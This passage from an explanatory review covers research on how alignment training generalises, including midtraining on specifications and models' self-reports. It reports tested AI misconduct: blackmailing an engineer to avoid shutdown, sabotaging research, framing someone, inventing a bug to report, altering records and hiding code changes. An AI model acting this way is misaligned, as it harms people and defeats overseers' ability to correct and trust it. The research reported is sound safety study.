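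Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each trained model with a copy from before the training. When the trained model gave an unsafe answer, its internal activity tended to be closer to the copy's. When the researchers chose whichever of the eight answers had the least similar activity in the two models, attacks succeeded 28% to 35% less often on average, depending on the test. This suggests that the old dispositions survived alongside the new reasoning, although the resemblance does not prove that they caused the unsafe answers.

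### Good actions and the reasons for them

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test scenario, Claude was working as a company's email agent when it learned that it was about to be shut down and found evidence of an engineer's affair. It sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools.

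The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of examples. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

| Further training | Size | Bait taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
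| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

To produce the examples that discussed values, the researchers added instructions, such as a commitment to honesty, while the model wrote its responses, then removed those instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in both sets of 30 million tokens, so the choice it demonstrated cannot explain the large difference between them. The reasoning probably does, but the added instructions may have changed the responses in other ways too.

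The advice is more striking because it does not resemble the test. A user describes a situation in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude says what it thinks the user should do. Claude has no tools and faces no threat of its own. The researchers produced these conversations as follows:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how the model should behave, into sections.
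2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the message.
5. Claude answered it, under instructions that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Without step 4, the trained model took the bait 2% of the time, which was within the margin of error. Without step 6, it did so 19% of the time, hardly better than with no further training. So advice about ethics was not enough by itself; the answers also had to match the constitution closely. The experiment does not show whether the closer match helped by improving the answers' reasons or their judgements.

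Training close to the test also risked improving behaviour only in similar situations. Training on examples of AIs resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour when the temptations were similar, but did not improve behaviour on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in the sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name seems to have worked as a proxy cue, like the red tape.

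Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. A model can apparently learn principles as facts about Claude without fully adopting them.

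Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. When Anthropic later simulated a wider range of workplaces, it found failures such as one agent altering records and another hiding a code change.

Rewards can also have broad effects without earlier training on documents about good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, which made up a small part of its reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than one that had the same amount of training without these conversations. Training on health conversations alone improved its behaviour outside health, and training that left out health and science still improved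 its answers about health.

This is good evidence that a trained disposition can extend well beyond its training examples. However, one of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking, so it does not cleanly test the effect of examples without reasons.

### The same examples after different documents

Robot B's training record fits several boundaries, and Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether words can settle which one a model learns. They wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both favoured the same cheeses, but one gave affordability as the reason and the other gave a liking for American culture. The researchers then trained two copies of a model:

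1. They generated many documents discussing each specification and trained one copy on each set.
2. They trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.
3. They tested both copies on subjects other than cheese.

Two copies of a language model were trained on identical conversations but different documents. The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. This difference must have come from the documents, but the documents alone had less effect than documents and conversations together.

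The method also worked on the blackmail test and similar ones. In one model, it lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%, compared with 48% after training on examples with chains of thought, as in deliberative alignment. In a newer model, the method lowered the rate from 54% to 7%, compared with 14% after training on the examples. These comparisons left out deliberative alignment's reinforcement learning stage. Training on many more examples also brought the newer model's rate close to zero without the documents.

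Li and colleagues also tested whether a specification should explain its rules. They compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that used the same amount of text to add detailed subrules. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations worked best at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety policy to justify something harmful. The older model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

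Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this effect of documents can be fragile. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Under a charter, crews were chosen by rules about qualifications and fair turns, while a profit-seeking dispatcher would choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on documents about the charter, then gave it 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a different crew from the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

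The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit took priority. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before. Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

The result is less surprising given that the 164 examples, though only 2% of the total, were the only ones that showed how to choose when the charter and profit conflict. The model followed these examples rather than a large collection of documents, which matters because real training data often contain a few bad examples.

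Teaching all the rules but demonstrating only some was not very effective either. The documents covered seven clauses of the charter, and the examples demonstrated five of them. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents. In a similar test with an invented programming language, training on examples of four rules made models less likely to follow four others they had only read about.

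Baines and colleagues say that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in their study. The charter in their study may also be a hard case, since it consists largely of tie-breaking procedures that nobody could work out from a general principle. Still, a prohibition often has to cover kinds of violation that nobody has demonstrated.

Documents that describe good behaviour without teaching a specification may do even less. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared a model trained on about 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well with one trained on as many in which they behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two models behaved about equally well on average in realistic tests of AI agents.

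### Practising reflections that never appear

Most of these studies measure what a model does and leave open what inside it has changed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, goes further. It reports an experiment in which training taught Claude Haiku 4.5 what to say about a situation but not what to do in it:

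1. The researchers had the model start 10,000 tasks and stopped each one partway through.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model twenty principles from Claude's constitution and had it write a short reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the unfinished task and the question.

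The model wrote no reflections in the tests that followed, and nobody asked it to. In one test, it summarised the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and created one to report. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another, the model's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive purpose, such as exaggerating legal risks to win fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

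The researchers used a method that finds patterns of internal activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later. After the training, patterns for words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active while the model was reading the test situations, before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed 176 patterns of this kind, the trained model's score on the bug test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. On the role-playing test, suppressing 63 patterns raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive, so that result is harder to interpret.

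The bug test is strong evidence that the training worked through internal representations related to honesty, which better scores alone could not have shown. But the test does not show that the model consults a rule. Like Cummins's chess program, the model could represent the circumstances, in this case that a summary would mislead its reader, and execute the rule without consulting it.

### Whether a trained tendency stays tacit

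A model trained only on examples can sometimes describe the rule it has learned, unlike a native speaker who follows a grammar she cannot describe. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples that always favoured the riskier option, such as a gamble on a larger reward over a guaranteed smaller one, but did not describe the choices as risky. When asked about its attitude to such decisions, a trained model could answer "Risk-seeking", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A model trained to write code with security flaws could similarly say that its code was insecure.

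In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would produce such descriptions. They restricted training to a very simple adjustment in a single layer of the network. The model trained to take risks still described itself correctly every time, and the one trained to write insecure code did so 85% of the time. Adding a single fixed pattern to the network's activity worked about as well as the training. The patterns for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, so the researchers had not found a general capacity for self-knowledge.

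This suggests that training may simply push the model's activity towards something like "risky", which affects both the options it chooses and the words it uses about itself. The model's description of itself would then be true, but the model would not have reached it by examining its own choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead takes the results as a sign of some real introspection. It also cites an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to weigh the features of their options according to randomly chosen numbers. The models could then report those numbers fairly accurately, which is harder to explain by a general push towards one word.

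Children can sometimes do something long before they can describe what they are doing. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that human learning continues after a learner can do a task successfully. On their account, a child first acquires a procedure that works but that the rest of her mind cannot use. She then "redescribes" it, forming new representations of what the procedure does. These let her vary it, combine it with other knowledge and eventually put it into words.

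Karmiloff-Smith's best-known evidence came from children balancing blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five usually balanced them by feel. Children of about six did worse, because they placed every block at its midpoint and declared the weighted ones impossible to balance. By eight or nine, children could balance both kinds. The six-year-olds had apparently formed a theory about balancing, and for a while they trusted it more than what they felt.

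Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the neural networks of their time could master a task but did not redescribe what they had learned. Betley's results do not clearly show that language models redescribe what they learn. The description seems to come from the same small change as the behaviour, and the model had already learned the word "risk" from its training text. Better evidence would be a model that used its description of the tendency for something new, such as correcting for it when a decision required caution. The block experiment also shows that an agent can become less reliable when it begins to state a rule, if the rule is too simple.

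Models' descriptions of their ordinary behaviour are much less accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, which is almost none. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about capable AI agents in general, with the same information, gave 0.28. Models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than they expected of AI agents in general.

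Other research has been more favourable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. These findings may be compatible. Betley's models had a single strong tendency that researchers had just given them, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how behaviour would vary across many situations. A model might report that it takes risks without knowing when it would give in to a user.

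A disposition trained by example does not have to stay tacit, but a model's account of its dispositions is weak evidence about them. The account can be a correct rule that the model does not use. For example, one model described carrying the one when it had added by a different method.

### Stating a rule and breaking it

Potham gave models a rule in plain words and measured whether they kept it. In the experiments that Potham (2025) reports in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, six language models moved through a grid of four squares by four towards a green goal. In half of the 1,440 runs, the instructions included a rule that overrode every other task, such as never moving onto red floor. Sometimes there was a safe way round the red squares, and sometimes the only way to keep the rule was to give up on the goal. The models kept the red-floor rule in the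 following shares of runs:

| Model | Runs without stepping on red |
|---|---|
| o4 mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% |

The two models that reasoned before acting did best. All six models are now old, and each figure comes from only 40 runs, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But they show that an agent can break a rule even when it has that rule in view as its highest priority. They do not show whether a model that broke the rule disregarded it or misread the grid and did not realise that the next square was red.

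The experiment also shows that a tester can easily mistake inability for obedience. Another rule forbade picking up a blue key. Llama 4 Scout kept this rule in 95% of runs and the more capable Llama 4 Maverick in only 30%, largely because Scout was bad at picking things up. Every model kept a third rule, to pick up a yellow ball before opening any door. Potham suggests that models find it easier to follow rules that say what to do than rules that say what not to do, but a model that never managed to open a door would also have kept the third rule.

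Keeping a rule can also require skill. In one layout with an easy detour around the red squares, models reached the goal in 80% of runs without the rule and only 14% with it. Some avoided the red squares but wandered back and forth without reaching the goal.

In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested newer models on a stated rule that conflicts with a familiar habit. Atomic chess looks like ordinary chess, but a capture also removes the capturing piece and most pieces next to it. They collected 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a terrible mistake in atomic chess. Although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the atomic rule word for word in their instructions, their moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much, on average, as their moves under the ordinary rules.

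Some of these mistakes could reflect the difficulty of calculating in an unfamiliar game. But Co and Konuganti also found cases in which an agent correctly reasoned that a move would break the stated rule and then played it anyway. Baines and colleagues saw something similar in a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its chain of thought and then chose the cheaper crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had ignored some clauses or forgotten them.

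Such an agent is like Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts every premise but does not draw the conclusion. It recognises a crossing, but that recognition does not control its actions. Robot A avoids this problem because an engineer programmed its planner to discard any route that fails the check. In a language model, the step from "this move breaks the rule" to choosing another move is itself a trained disposition, and more text about the rule will not necessarily strengthen it. Developers could add a separate program that blocks any move the agent judges forbidden, much as Leela's program blocks illegal moves. That would prevent the error in atomic chess, but it would not help a model that does not detect that it is stepping onto red floor.
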